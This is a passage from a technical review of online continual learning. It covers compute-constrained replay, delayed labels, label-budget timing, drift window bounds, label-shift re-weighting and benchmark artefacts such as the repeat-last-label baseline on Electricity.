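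For $k = 3$, the schedule is:

| Step | Model that makes the prediction | Training in the background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Starts on batch 1 |
| 2 and 3 | Original | Continues on batch 1 |
| 4 | Trained on batch 1 | Starts on batch 4 |
| 5 and 6 | Trained on batch 1 | Continues on batch 4 |
| 7 | Trained on batches 1 and 4 | Starts on batch 7 |

The system never trains on two thirds of the batches. If the correct labels change at step 2, a method that keeps up can start using the new labels at step 3, while this system can't until step 7.

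Ghunaim and colleagues ran the test on CLOC, a dataset that Cai, Sener and Koltun introduced in 2021. It contains 39 million photographs from 2007 to 2014, and the classifier has to predict which of 712 regions each one comes from. The photographs arrive in date order, so the stream contains natural shifts. Photographs close together in the stream often share a label, which makes recent labels especially useful.

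At each step, the methods received 128 new photographs and added 128 from a memory of 40,000:

| Method | What it adds to simple replay | $k$ | Online accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | – | 1 | 20.3% |
| ACE | A different loss for new and replayed examples | 1 | 19.4% |
| LwF | A penalty for departing from an earlier model's predictions | 4/3 | 18.7% |
| RWalk | A penalty for changing parameters that mattered earlier | 2 | 16.1% |
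| PoLRS | Three copies of the model, to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 13.6% |
| MIR | A search for the most useful examples to replay | 5/2 | 11.9% |
| GSS | Extra computation to keep the memory diverse | 6 | 9.1% |

Accuracy falls almost exactly in order of cost, which suggests that skipped batches are to blame.

### Would more hardware help?

An operator could give PoLRS three times as much hardware so that it skips nothing. Ghunaim and colleagues tested this case too, but gave simple replay the same amount of computation by running extra gradient steps on each batch. Simple replay then beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17.

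When simple replay took no extra steps, PoLRS only matched it, and MIR and GSS did worse. These methods did badly on CLOC even when they trained on every batch, so skipped batches explain only part of their poor results. RWalk beat simple replay without the extra steps but lost to it when replay took them, which is why the comparison needs equal computation.

*Ferret* (2025) runs several workers in parallel to avoid losing data, but its memory use grows in proportion to the number of workers. Running updates in parallel also doesn't make any single update finish sooner.

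In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) object to measuring a stream's speed by another method's computation, because a real deployment has a limit in milliseconds, set for example by a camera's frame rate. They compared nine methods of adapting ResNet-50 without labels, on 15 kinds of image corruption under 16 time constraints. The method that won most often with unlimited time lost in 211 of the 240 combinations, and no other method won consistently.

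The strictest setting has only one processor, so an input that arrives while the system is busy may never get a prediction. A method that misses half its inputs must then be twice as accurate as the fixed model on the rest to match that model's overall accuracy. The protocol with $k$ is less strict because it assumes that the system can train and predict at the same time.

### Updates cheap enough for every input

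A labelled memory avoids most of this problem because writing to it takes so little time. Prabhu and colleagues' system predicts a label by a vote among the nearest stored examples, then stores the new feature vector with its true label. It doesn't mix in a fixed model's predictions. Its online accuracy exceeded that of the best replay method by about 5 points on CLOC and 35 points on CGLM, a stream of 580,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks. The replay methods could draw on every past example, so limited storage doesn't explain the gap.

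However, the memory learned after every photograph, while the replay methods learned after batches of 64 or 128. Updating that often is an advantage of a memory, but where neighbouring photographs share a label, the system can gain a lot just by repeating the last answer. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this repetition.

Using little compute isn't enough on its own, either. Several other classifiers that learned from the same fixed features, one example at a time, fell to chance accuracy on CLOC.

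DuoCL, from November 2026, challenges the conclusion that simple replay is the best choice under time pressure. It calculates the last layer directly instead of taking gradient steps. For each feature vector $h_t$, it updates two running sums:

$$G \leftarrow G + h_t h_t^\top, \qquad C \leftarrow C + h_t e_{y_t}^\top$$

Here $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere. The last layer's weights are then

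$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C$$

where the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the solution stable. Updating the sums takes about 1% as much computation as a prediction. Solving for $W$ takes longer, so the system does that only once every several batches. *Online Continual Learning with Dynamic Label Hierarchies* (2026) also found that methods with direct solutions of this kind processed more examples per second than gradient-based fine-tuning.

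In the background, DuoCL trains the rest of the network on a sample of recent examples. This changes the feature vectors, so the old sums no longer match the new vectors. The system uses the sampled examples' old and new vectors to estimate a matrix that converts old vectors into new ones, then applies it to the sums. A labelled memory could convert its stored vectors the same way after retraining, without the original inputs, but only approximately.

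Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed computation worth either three predictions or one for each arriving input. Simple replay needs six, so it trained on every second batch under the larger budget and every sixth under the smaller one. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and CLEAR-100 contains photographs that span several years:

| Method | CIFAR-100, larger budget | CIFAR-100, smaller | CLEAR-100, larger | CLEAR-100, smaller |
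|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 28.6% | 19.4% | 73.1% | 52.2% |
| ACE | 24.0% | 17.5% | 76.6% | 62.7% |
| DuoCL | 36.6% | 36.5% | 84.0% | 83.9% |

ACE beat simple replay on CLEAR-100, so the ranking on CLOC doesn't hold everywhere. DuoCL lost almost nothing when the budget shrank.

Most of its advantage seems to come from the last layer. In a separate CIFAR-100 test, where the mix of classes changed over time, directly calculating that layer alone gave a final accuracy of 81.7%. Training the rest of the network as well raised this to 86.6%, while the best competing gradient-based method reached 61.7%. All these networks started with good features from earlier training. The sums also give every past example equal weight, which would be a disadvantage under concept drift.

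### When labels arrive late

*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* tests what happens when updates keep up but labels don't. At step $t$, the system predicts the labels of batch $t$, receives the labels of batch $t-d$, and trains on those. The amount of computation per step is the same for every $d$. On CLOC, simple replay gave these results:

| Delay $d$, in batches of 128 | Online accuracy |
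|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2% |
| 10 | 15.8% |
| 50 | 12.8% |
| 100 | 11.7% |

CLOC averages about 13,000 photographs a day, so 100 batches span roughly one day and 10 batches a little over two hours. Half of the loss therefore occurred within about two hours. Places don't change that fast, so much of the benefit of immediate labels probably comes from runs of photographs with the same label. The pattern on CGLM was similar, with a loss of 7.9 points by $d = 10$ and only 1.5 more by $d = 100$.

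More computation didn't reliably help. Extra gradient steps made little difference on CLOC at $d = 100$, but on CGLM they continued to improve accuracy at about the same rate as with shorter delays.

These losses are for networks trained on whole batches, so the numbers don't apply to a memory that learns from one input at a time. But such a memory can't use a label before it arrives either, and it will lose the most accuracy where it depends on the last few labels.

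Late labels also weaken the guarantee for the Bayesian mixing weight. If each label arrives $d$ inputs late, the system can rotate through $d+1$ separate weights, so that the label from a weight's previous turn arrives before its next one. Each weight loses at most $\ln 2$ compared with the better component, so the total excess loss is at most $(d+1)\ln 2$. For a delay of 100 inputs, this bound is 70, compared with 0.69 when labels arrive immediately. Late labels also worsen the memory's predictions, and the bound doesn't include that effect.

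*Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) cites a more general result for a learner that chooses among $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds and sees every option's result after a delay of $d$ rounds. The best achievable regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T(d+1)\ln K}$, so a delay of 99 rounds makes it ten times as large as it would be with no delay.

The system also has to store every feature vector until its label arrives. With a million card payments a day, 256 numbers per payment and a 30-day label delay, this takes about 31 gigabytes, which is easy for a server but not for a small device.

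### Learning while labels are pending

While the system waits for labels, it already has the newer inputs. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* tested 12 methods that learn from these inputs without labels, including Tent, pseudo-labelling and self-supervised learning (training on tasks that need no labels, such as matching two altered versions of one image). On the three larger datasets, none of them beat simple replay on the late labels when given equal computation. The best test-time adaptation method was about 4 points worse than replay on CLOC with $d = 10$. Some methods beat replay only on Yearbook, a small set of school portraits, by up to 2.3 points.

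Computation was a large part of the problem, because a gradient step on unlabelled images replaces one on labelled images. When all methods had an equal number of updates instead, some self-supervised methods did better than simple replay, by up to 0.7 points on the first tenth of CLOC.

The paper's own remedy, importance-weighted memory sampling, uses the new inputs only to choose which old examples to train on:

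1. The model predicts a label for each new image.
2. The system finds stored examples whose true label matches that prediction.
3. It picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the cosine between its feature vector and the new image's. If two examples have cosines of 0.9 and 0.3, it picks the closer one 75% of the time.
4. It trains on the chosen examples instead of the newest labelled batch.

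This table shows how much of the accuracy lost to the delay the method recovered:

| Dataset | $d = 10$ | $d = 50$ | $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| CGLM | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 140% | 67% | 45% |
| Yearbook | 1% | 0% | 0% |

On CLOC at $d = 100$, this raised accuracy to 13.1%. The paper gives conflicting figures for the losses on FMoW, so that row is less certain.

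Some of the benefit comes from not training on the newest late batch. On CGLM, replacing that batch with random stored examples also improved accuracy significantly, though less than choosing similar ones. The method is limited by which examples are in memory. On Yearbook, the classifier has to tell men from women in portraits from 1930 to 2013. When many men began to wear their hair long, the memory had no labelled examples of the new look to choose from.

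A labelled memory already gives more weight to similar examples at each prediction, so this remedy would help it less. It would have the same difficulty with the portraits.

Importance-weighted memory sampling also did poorly in a test with one input at a time. *DT-GOL* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made more errors than a plain online learner on eight of 12 small streams of tabular data, such as credit records. The method was designed for large image datasets, which are very different from these streams.

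Their alternative keeps one classifier that learns only from true labels, however late they arrive. For each prediction, it copies this classifier, trains the copy on estimated labels for the pending inputs, averages the two classifiers' predictions and discards the copy. The method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 11 of the 12 streams. Removing the estimated labels lowered accuracy by only about 3% on average.

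No method can learn a new rule from labels that haven't arrived. If a sudden change cuts accuracy from 90% to 60% and labels arrive 500 inputs late, a system that relies on labels alone makes about 150 extra mistakes before it receives the first label that reflects the change.

### Choosing when to ask for a label

Where each label costs money, the system can't request one for every input and has to decide when to do so. WISE-ATTA, the method of Huzaifa and colleagues, works with batches of 64 images and requests at most one label per batch. It counts the images in the batch with low-entropy predictions and compares the count with those of the last 250 batches. If the current batch ranks high enough, the system requests a label.

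The system asks for a label when the model is confident, on the reasoning that a single correction helps more when the model is already adapting reliably and may have little effect when most of its predictions are poor. Within the chosen batch, it requests a label for the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy of the model.

The required rank depends on how much of the budget the system has used. If $r$ is the target number of labels per batch and $u_t$ the number used before batch $t$, the system asks when the batch is in the top fraction

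$$\tilde r_t = r + \frac{rt - u_t}{50}$$

of recent batches. With a target of 0.5, a system that has used 55 labels by batch 100 is five over budget, so it asks only if the batch is in the top 40%. If it falls more than one label behind, it asks regardless of rank.

On a continuous stream of corrupted images, ResNet-50 had these error rates:

| When the system asks | Labels per batch | Error |
|---|---|---|
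| Never (ETA, the best unlabelled method tested) | 0 | 56.9% |
| At even intervals | 0.5 | 54.9% |
| When WISE-ATTA's rule says so | 0.5 | 54.2% |
| Every batch | 1 | 53.3% |

Timing matters more when labels are scarcer. With one label for every five batches, the rule reduced average error to 55.7% across two other datasets and two networks, compared with 58.0% for evenly spaced labels. On the 50,000 sketches in ImageNet-K, about 156 labels cut the error of a vision transformer, a newer type of network, from 66.8% to 59.1%, or roughly 25 fewer mistakes per label.

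The rule tends to request labels more often early in the stream, when more predictions remain that a correction can benefit. The experiments compared it only with even and random timing, so a simpler rule that requests most of its labels early might do as well.

Labels can do more harm than good if they arrive late. With one label for every two batches, the transformer's error on the sketches was 58.0% when labels arrived immediately, 67.9% when they arrived 50 batches late and 93.0% when they arrived 200 batches late. Even with the 50-batch delay, its error was slightly higher than with no labels. ResNet-50 was much less sensitive, and its error rose from 64.6% to 66.2% with the longest delay.

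The rule still helped with batches of 16 images, reducing ResNet-50's error on one dataset from 56.5% with even timing to 55.1%. But with single inputs, the count of confident predictions can only be 0 or 1, which is too coarse to rank the inputs. A labelled memory that learns one input at a time would need a different score, such as the average entropy over the last few dozen inputs.

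## Under which distribution shifts does adaptation help, and under which does it hurt?

Adapting online, like retraining by an operator, requires choosing how far back to learn from, even when every label arrives on time. If the data change too fast, no amount of history produces a better classifier than the fixed model.

### How many labels to learn from

Suppose a system picks, from a set of candidate classifiers, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the last $w$ labelled examples. The excess error of the chosen classifier is its error rate on current data minus that of the best candidate. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) splits a bound on this excess error into two parts.

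The statistical part of the error comes from having few examples and is about $\sqrt{d/w}$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidate classifiers can label in every possible way. If the system only adjusts the score above which a message counts as spam, $d = 1$.

The other part comes from drift. Let $\Delta$ be the most that any candidate's error rate can change from one step to the next. The oldest example is about $w$ steps old, so it can misrepresent current error rates by up to $w\Delta$. Leaving out constant factors, the bound is

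$$E(w) = \sqrt{\frac{d}{w}} + w\Delta$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window, and substituting it back gives the lowest bound:

$$w^* = \left(\frac{d}{4\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad E(w^*) \approx 1.89\,(d\Delta)^{1/3}$$

With $d = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$, the best window is about 292 examples and the bound is 0.088. If drift is eight times as fast, at $\Delta = 0.0008$, the best window shrinks to about 73 examples and the bound doubles to 0.175. For a fixed model whose current excess error is 0.10, the calculation favours adaptation under the slow drift and keeping the fixed model under the fast drift. The break-even point is at about $\Delta = 0.00015$.

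Complexity matters as much as drift, because the bound depends only on their product. With $d = 100$, even the slow drift gives a bound of 0.41. This is a strong reason to keep a trained model and learn only a few parameters from the stream.

These numbers only illustrate the trade-off. The 0.10 is an actual error, while 0.175 is a worst-case limit, and the adapted classifier could do much better. The limit assumes that every step of drift makes old examples more misleading, and it treats all examples as if they were as old as the oldest. The constants also matter, and the theory assumes independent examples, whereas CLOC contains runs of similar photographs. A nearest-neighbour vote can also fit any labelling of its stored examples, so it has no finite $d$. However, Mazzetto and Upfal prove that no algorithm can improve on the general form of the bound in the worst case, so fast drift is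 an obstacle for all algorithms, not just those that use windows.

An operator who doesn't know the drift rate can run both the fixed and the adaptive classifier and mix their predictions, since the $\ln 2$ bound limits the extra loss if adaptation doesn't help.

### When the target keeps moving

Ordinary regret compares a system with the best single rule for the whole stream. This can be too easy a standard. If the correct labels of a two-label problem reverse halfway through, every fixed rule gets half of the stream wrong on average, and a system that guesses at random has almost no regret. Dynamic regret instead compares the system with the best classifier for each step:

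$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\mathrm{Acc}_t(h_t^*) - \mathrm{Acc}_t(h_t)\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the classifier in use at step $t$, $h_t^*$ is the best candidate for that step's data, and $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is accuracy on that data.

No method can keep dynamic regret low on every stream. Suppose a coin toss at each step decides whether the labels are the usual ones or reversed. The best classifier for each step is always right, but past labels contain no information about the next toss, so any system is right only half the time and its dynamic regret grows by an average of 0.5 per step. Baby, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, note that learning is impossible in general if the number of switches grows in proportion to the length of the stream.

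Constant change is less of a problem if it doesn't accumulate. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example with two small groups of inputs whose labels flip back and forth, so the rule changes by $\Delta$ at every step, but no past rule differs from the current one by more than $\Delta$. The system can therefore learn from the entire history. With $\Delta = 0.001$, $d = 2$ and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 0.005, ignoring constants and a small logarithmic term. A system that chose its window from $\Delta$ alone would use only the latest 79 examples and have a bound of 0.24.

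### Choosing the history automatically

Operators rarely know $\Delta$ in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm finds a suitable window without estimating it:

1. Start with the most recent example, so $r = 1$.
2. Compare the last $r$ examples with the last $2r$, and find the largest difference that any candidate's error rate shows between the two sets.
3. If the difference is small enough to be due to chance, double $r$ and repeat.
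4. Otherwise, stop and learn from the last $r$ examples.

The resulting error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, apart from a very slowly growing term. If there is no drift, the window keeps doubling until it covers at least half of the history. ADWIN also compares older and newer data, but it tracks the errors of one classifier, so it would not detect a case where that classifier's error rate stays the same while another candidate becomes much better.

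The guarantee's threshold is too cautious for practical use. With both constants in the threshold set to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm never stops before 4,096 examples, even if every label has just reversed.

The second step also takes a lot of computation. With two labels, the system can do it by reversing the labels of the newer half of the examples and finding the candidate that best fits the combined set. A good fit means that the two halves disagree. For a neural network, this would require training a new network at every doubling.

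Baby and colleagues avoid that search with AWE (accuracy weighted ensemble), which runs several copies of any online learner. The copies start at different times and run for different lengths, so some have learned from a long history and others only from the latest data. The number of active copies grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length. After a lasting shift, at least one active copy has trained only on the new data, and on at least a quarter of it. In one example from the paper, the data change at round 3, and by the start of round 9 one copy has trained on five of the six new rounds and nothing older.

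AWE receives labels in batches and sets aside part of each batch to test the copies. For each copy, it uses the doubling rule to choose how many past test examples to count. The rule takes little computation because it compares the accuracy of one existing classifier on two spans of data. AWE then averages the copies' outputs, giving more weight to more accurate copies. It uses this average for the next batch if the average tests better than the best single copy, and otherwise uses that copy.

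The analysis assumes that the data usually stay the same, or nearly the same, from one batch to the next. If $V$ measures the total drift over $T$ batches and $m$ is the number of test examples per batch, the dynamic regret is at most of order

$$T^{2/3}\left(\frac{V}{m}\right)^{1/3} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{m}}$$

plus whatever accuracy the best available copy or average lacks compared with the best possible classifier. Dividing the first term by $T$ gives $(V/Tm)^{1/3}$, so the average loss again depends on the cube root of the drift rate.

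Baby and colleagues tested AWE with five online learners on satellite images, news headlines and research papers, all of which changed naturally over time. AWE improved average accuracy in all 15 combinations of learner and dataset, by 0.13 to 3.24 points. SAOL, an earlier method that also combines copies with different starting times, lowered accuracy in 12 of the 15, by up to 6.16 points. One reason may be that its copies can start too late. In an example from the paper, after seven rounds of new data, SAOL's active copies have trained on only one of them.

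AWE's gains are consistent but small, and training several copies takes several times as much computation. The experiments didn't give the single learner the same amount of computation, and extra gradient steps on each batch made a large difference in Ghunaim and colleagues' tests. AWE also sometimes lost accuracy immediately after an abrupt shift, because its weights still reflected the previous data, but it recovered quickly.

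A labelled memory could use the same idea with fewer computing resources. The system could make separate predictions from the last 50, 200 and 800 entries, and give more weight to whichever had been most accurate recently. This requires a date on each entry, so it wouldn't work with the merged cells of a Labeled Memory Network.

### Label shift: re-weighting is enough

Label shift is the easiest kind to correct, because the system only has to learn how common each label is. Let $P$ stand for probabilities in the training data and $Q$ for those in use. Bayes' rule gives

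$$Q(y \mid x) \propto Q(y)\,Q(x \mid y)$$

Under label shift, inputs within each label look the same as before, so $Q(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y)$. Applying Bayes' rule again to $P(x \mid y)$ and dropping the factor $P(x)$, which is the same for every label, gives

$$Q(y \mid x) \propto \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\,P(y \mid x)$$

The system therefore multiplies each of the fixed model's probabilities by the label's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the products to sum to one. This doesn't require changing any feature vector or parameter. Suppose two labels each made up half of the training data, but now make up 90% and 10%. If the fixed model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the products are $0.4 \times 1.8 = 0.72$ and $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. After rescaling, these become about 0.86 and 0.14, so the prediction switches from the second label to the first.

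Royer and Lampert, in *Classifier Adaptation at Prediction Time*, estimate the new shares by counting revealed labels. If the shares keep changing, they count only the last 100 labels. With $K$ possible labels, of which label $y$ appeared $n_y$ times, the estimate is

$$\frac{n_y + \tfrac12}{100 + \tfrac{K}{2}}$$

Adding one half to each label's count keeps a label that hasn't appeared yet from getting a probability of zero. Its share is $\tfrac{1}{21}$ that of a label that has appeared ten times. Royer and Lampert prove that re-weighting by the true shares is optimal if the fixed model's probabilities were correct for the training data. An overconfident model doesn't meet this condition.

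Re-weighting can do harm even when nothing has shifted. Suppose both labels still make up half of the stream, and the fixed model again gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. If the system counts only the last ten labels, the prediction changes when seven or more are the first label, which happens by chance 17% of the time. With a window of 100, the threshold is 61, which is reached less than 2% of the time.

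A fixed window can also be the wrong length when the label mix changes in a regular cycle. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* that a window matching the period of the changes could perform poorly. A window that covers a full cycle always contains the average mix of labels, so the estimate hardly moves. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) instead chooses the window length from the data. It also estimates the statistical error from the data, which can give a tighter bound than a worst-case formula.

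Wu and colleagues also show how to correct label shift without any labels. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time on each of two labels and now predicts the first label for 74% of inputs. If the first label's true share is $q$, then $0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.74$, so $q = 0.9$. An operator whose labels arrive months late could use this method while waiting for them. But the method can fail if the inputs within a label have changed too, because the classifier may no longer be right 80% of the time on each label.

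Wu and colleagues measured regret against the best fixed re-weighting for the whole stream. *Online Label Shift* (2023), which studies the problem both with and without labels, argues that dynamic regret is a better measure when class shares keep changing. If a disease is common in winter and rare in summer, the best fixed re-weighting is a compromise that fits neither season well.

### What fixed features can't separate

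Under covariate shift, old labels remain correct, so nothing in the memory needs to be deleted. Whether the memory can help depends on how well the feature vectors separate the classes. Suppose the network gives dusk photographs of robins and blackbirds clearly different feature vectors, but its final layer classifies them all as blackbirds. A few stored examples of each may be enough to correct the error.

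If the network instead gives both birds the same feature vectors at dusk, no memory can tell them apart, however many labels it has. When the two are equally common, accuracy on them can't exceed 50%. To separate them, the system would have to change the earlier layers, through retraining or a parameter update. If the fixed model already classifies dusk photographs as well as its features allow, a memory can only add noise.

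A memory of stored examples can help with new classes only if the network's features separate them. A network trained to tell birds from aircraft may discard the details that distinguish one aircraft from another, and a memory can't restore them. If the features do separate the new classes, a single stored example can be enough to start recognising one, although the system always gets the first example wrong unless it can answer "new".

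A constant mixing weight can prevent the classifier from predicting a new class. The fixed model gives the new class a probability of zero, so if the memory has a weight of 0.3, the combined probability is at most 0.3, even when the memory gives the class a probability of 1. A familiar label then beats the new class if the fixed model gives it more than about 0.43, because $0.7 \times 0.43 \approx 0.3$. A weight that varies by label, as in a Labeled Memory Network, can avoid this.

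### Old examples under concept drift

In concept drift, by contrast, the inputs look the same, so the features may still be good, but old labels are now wrong.

When the correct label for an input changes, old entries can delay adaptation in a memory that adds up similarities for each label, as the neural cache does. For example, the memory might have 20 entries near the input, all with the old label, while the fixed model gives the old label a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.1. With a mixing weight of 0.5, the memory has to give the new label a probability above 0.9 before the prediction changes. If all entries are equally similar to the input, that takes more than 180 examples with the new label. If the system deletes the 20 old entries, it takes only one.

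A larger memory can therefore be a disadvantage. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, found something similar for replay, which uses stored examples only for training. Their networks learned image classes in stages, with a memory of either 500 or 5,000 images. At later stages, familiar classes returned with the pixels of each image rearranged. Ashrafee and colleagues call this concept drift, but the old images would still have the same correct labels, so in the narrower sense used here it is closer to covariate shift.

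On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one such change had these effects on final accuracy:

| Method | Stored images | No change | Change, no response | Change, memory realigned | Change, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 500 | 34.4% | 32.4% | 51.9% | 56.0% |
| Simple replay | 5,000 | 66.2% | 47.6% | 73.9% | 75.3% |
| ACE | 500 | 57.3% | 37.7% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
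| ACE | 5,000 | 68.8% | 44.6% | 73.6% | 71.1% |

With simple replay, the change lowered performance by 2 points when the memory was small and by nearly 19 when it was large. Across five replay methods, two datasets and one or two changes, the loss was greater with the larger memory in 19 of 20 comparisons. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a network with a small memory forgets more anyway and so depends less on outdated examples.

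Although the networks with the larger memory lost more accuracy after the change, they still ended up more accurate on CIFAR-10 for every method. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they ended up less accurate in three of ten comparisons. They lost more partly because they were more accurate before the change.

The remedy, Adaptive Memory Realignment, works one class at a time:

1. When a familiar class returns, a separate pre-trained network computes the entropy of its predictions for the stored images and for the new ones.
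2. A statistical test compares the two sets of values. If 80% of the stored images have an entropy below 0.5 but only 30% of the new ones do, for example, the gap at that point is 0.5. The test uses the largest gap at any point.
3. If the gap is too large, the system deletes every stored image of that class and fills the free space with newly labelled ones.

Random replacement would remove outdated images much more slowly. Even if every new image replaced a randomly chosen stored one, 500 new images would remove only about 10% of the outdated images from a memory of 5,000.

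Realignment came close to full relearning, or beat it, with far fewer new labels. But it also raised accuracy well above the level without any change, from 34.4% to 51.9% for simple replay with the small memory, which repairing the damage can't explain. The new images probably also counteracted ordinary forgetting, and the experiments don't clearly separate the benefit of adding them from the benefit of deleting the old ones.

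An experiment with natural changes supports the same conclusion. Ashrafee and colleagues trained on photographs from about 2004 to 2005, then brought the same classes back with photographs from 2012 to 2014. With no response to the change, simple replay lost only 0.7 points of accuracy, yet realignment raised accuracy by 7.2 points. The natural change did far less damage than rearranging pixels, but it was also harder to detect. The entropy test missed about half of the shifts, while a test that compared feature vectors found almost all of them.

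Realignment can also do harm. On a 200-class dataset, with only 500 images stored, it reduced one method's accuracy from 10.7% to 7.3%. If a class has several typical appearances, a change in one of them can lead the system to delete good examples of the others. Comparing revealed labels with stored ones could detect concept drift more directly, but a run of wrong labels would look the same as drift.

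### When old conditions return

Deleting old examples hurts if the old conditions come back. For instance, a shop's customers may behave differently at weekends, and a classifier that keeps only the last two days of examples would have to relearn the weekend pattern every Saturday.

A large memory handles recurring conditions without any special mechanism if the inputs show which condition applies. For example, daylight photographs resemble each other, so the system can find the relevant entries even after months of pictures taken at dusk. But if the same input needs one label on weekdays and another at weekends, the entries contradict each other. The system can then add the day of the week to the input, or keep a separate memory for each condition and use Fixed Share to shift weight to the memory that has been most accurate recently.

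The fixed model already retains what it learned under one set of conditions, those of the training data. When those conditions return, the system only needs to lower the memory's weight.

AWE preserves less of what it learned from old distributions, because each copy stops making predictions at the end of its assigned period. When an old distribution returns, the copies that fit it best may no longer be in use. The copy that started with the stream is still in use, but it has since trained on data from other distributions.

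### Why combine offline and online learning?

Li and Guo (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction Theory Combining Offline and Online Learning*, analyse a system that learns some parameters before deployment and tracks others in use. It predicts numbers instead of labels, but its structure is close to that of a network with an adaptable final layer:

$$y_{t+1} = \beta_t \cdot \phi_t(\alpha, x_t) + \text{noise}$$

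The function $\phi_t$ turns the input into a list of features, as the earlier layers of a network do. The system estimates the function's parameters $\alpha$ from past data and then fixes them. The weights $\beta_t$ drift, so the system corrects them after each outcome with a small step proportional to the error. It runs several copies with different starting weights and mixes their predictions according to past squared error, using the same kind of rule as Zhao and Hoi.

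Li and Guo bound the average squared error by the sum of three terms. The first covers the mismatch between the earlier data and the data in use, the second covers any failure to find the best fit to the earlier data, and the third depends on the amount of earlier data, the noise and how fast $\beta_t$ drifts. Online correction can't entirely remove the first two, because tracking the weights well doesn't improve poorly learned features.

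Without adaptation, a model can get worse without limit. For example, suppose the correct value of a single weight increases by 1, then by $\tfrac12$, then by $\tfrac13$, and so on. After 1,000 steps it has moved by about 7.5, and after a million by about 14.4. A fixed model's error grows with the total drift since training, even if its features are perfect and there is no noise. Online correction only has to keep up with the current rate of drift, which shrinks at each step here, so its average error stays within a constant multiple of the noise level.

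Offline learning gives the online stage better starting predictions. It also leaves fewer parameters to track, which is the same advantage as a small $d$ in the window calculation. Training in several environments helps further, because part of the mismatch term disappears if the weights in use are a combination of those from the training environments. AURA similarly learns in advance which directions of change are useful.

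In a simulation, Li and Guo's system predicted better than a version with fixed weights, even though its estimate of $\alpha$ started out poor and never improved. A single copy with badly chosen starting weights had large errors at first but eventually predicted better than the fixed version too. The theory requires the operator to know limits on the size of the weights, features and noise, and nobody has yet extended it to a classifier with a labelled memory.

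## Does higher accuracy on the next input show better generalisation?

A system that tracks drift well should have high online accuracy, but high online accuracy doesn't prove that a system tracks drift. If neighbouring inputs tend to share a label, a program can score well by always predicting the last revealed label, without looking at the input. The accuracy of this repeat-the-last-label baseline is

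$$A_{\text{last}} = \sum_y P(y)\,P(y_t = y \mid y_{t-1} = y)$$

If each label is independent of the one before, a baseline that always predicts the previous label has an expected accuracy of $\sum_y P(y)^2$, which is 50% for two equally common labels. If the same two labels come in runs of ten on average, the baseline is wrong only at the start of each run, so its accuracy is 90%.

### The Electricity benchmark

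Electricity is probably the most popular dataset for testing adaptive classifiers. It has 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia, between 1996 and 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the last 24 hours. A price well above that average at 6 pm is usually still above it at 6:30, so the labels come in long runs.

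Žliobaitė (2013) pointed out in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* that repeating the last label is right 85% of the time on this benchmark. The label is "down" 58% of the time, so repeating it would be right only 51% of the time if the labels were independent. The 85% figure implies that the label stays the same for nearly seven records on average, or about three and a half hours.

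Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, compared this baseline with Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, combined with a drift detector. The baseline had higher online accuracy on all three streams:

| Stream | Repeat the last label | Naive Bayes with drift detection |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.33% | 81.23% |
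| Forest Covertype (types of woodland) | 95.07% | 88.04% |
| Poker-hand (types of card hand) | 74.51% | 61.96% |

The Poker-hand result is an artefact of the order of the examples in the file. Each hand is dealt from a full deck, so it contains no information about the next one, and repeating the last label in the original file scores only 43%, as expected by chance. The version in the table comes from the website of MOA, a popular software package for data streams. Its examples are in a different order, and Souza and colleagues could not explain why.

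*Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues, 2014) surveys 18 published results for adaptive classifiers on the Electricity dataset. Only six beat the baseline, and the highest, 89.6%, came from a subset of the data.

When consecutive records often share a label, even a drift detector that raises alarms at random can improve accuracy. Žliobaitė tested such a detector in a system that ignored the inputs and predicted the most common label since the last alarm. Its accuracy was 58% with no alarms and 85% with an alarm after every record, because discarding its history more often made it behave more like the baseline that repeats the last label.

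Žliobaitė and colleagues then repeated the test with a real classifier, Naive Bayes. They shuffled the inputs within each class but kept the order of the labels, which removed any drift in the inputs and preserved the runs of identical labels. Random alarms still raised accuracy. When they shuffled the whole stream, which also removed the runs, frequent alarms lowered accuracy. A drift detector can therefore improve online accuracy even when the data contain no drift.

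### RAM-OL and the missing baseline

Du (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation*, presented RAM-OL in December 2025. It is a small neural network that learns from every revealed label, with help from a memory of recent examples. For each input, it does the following:

1. The network makes its prediction without consulting the memory.
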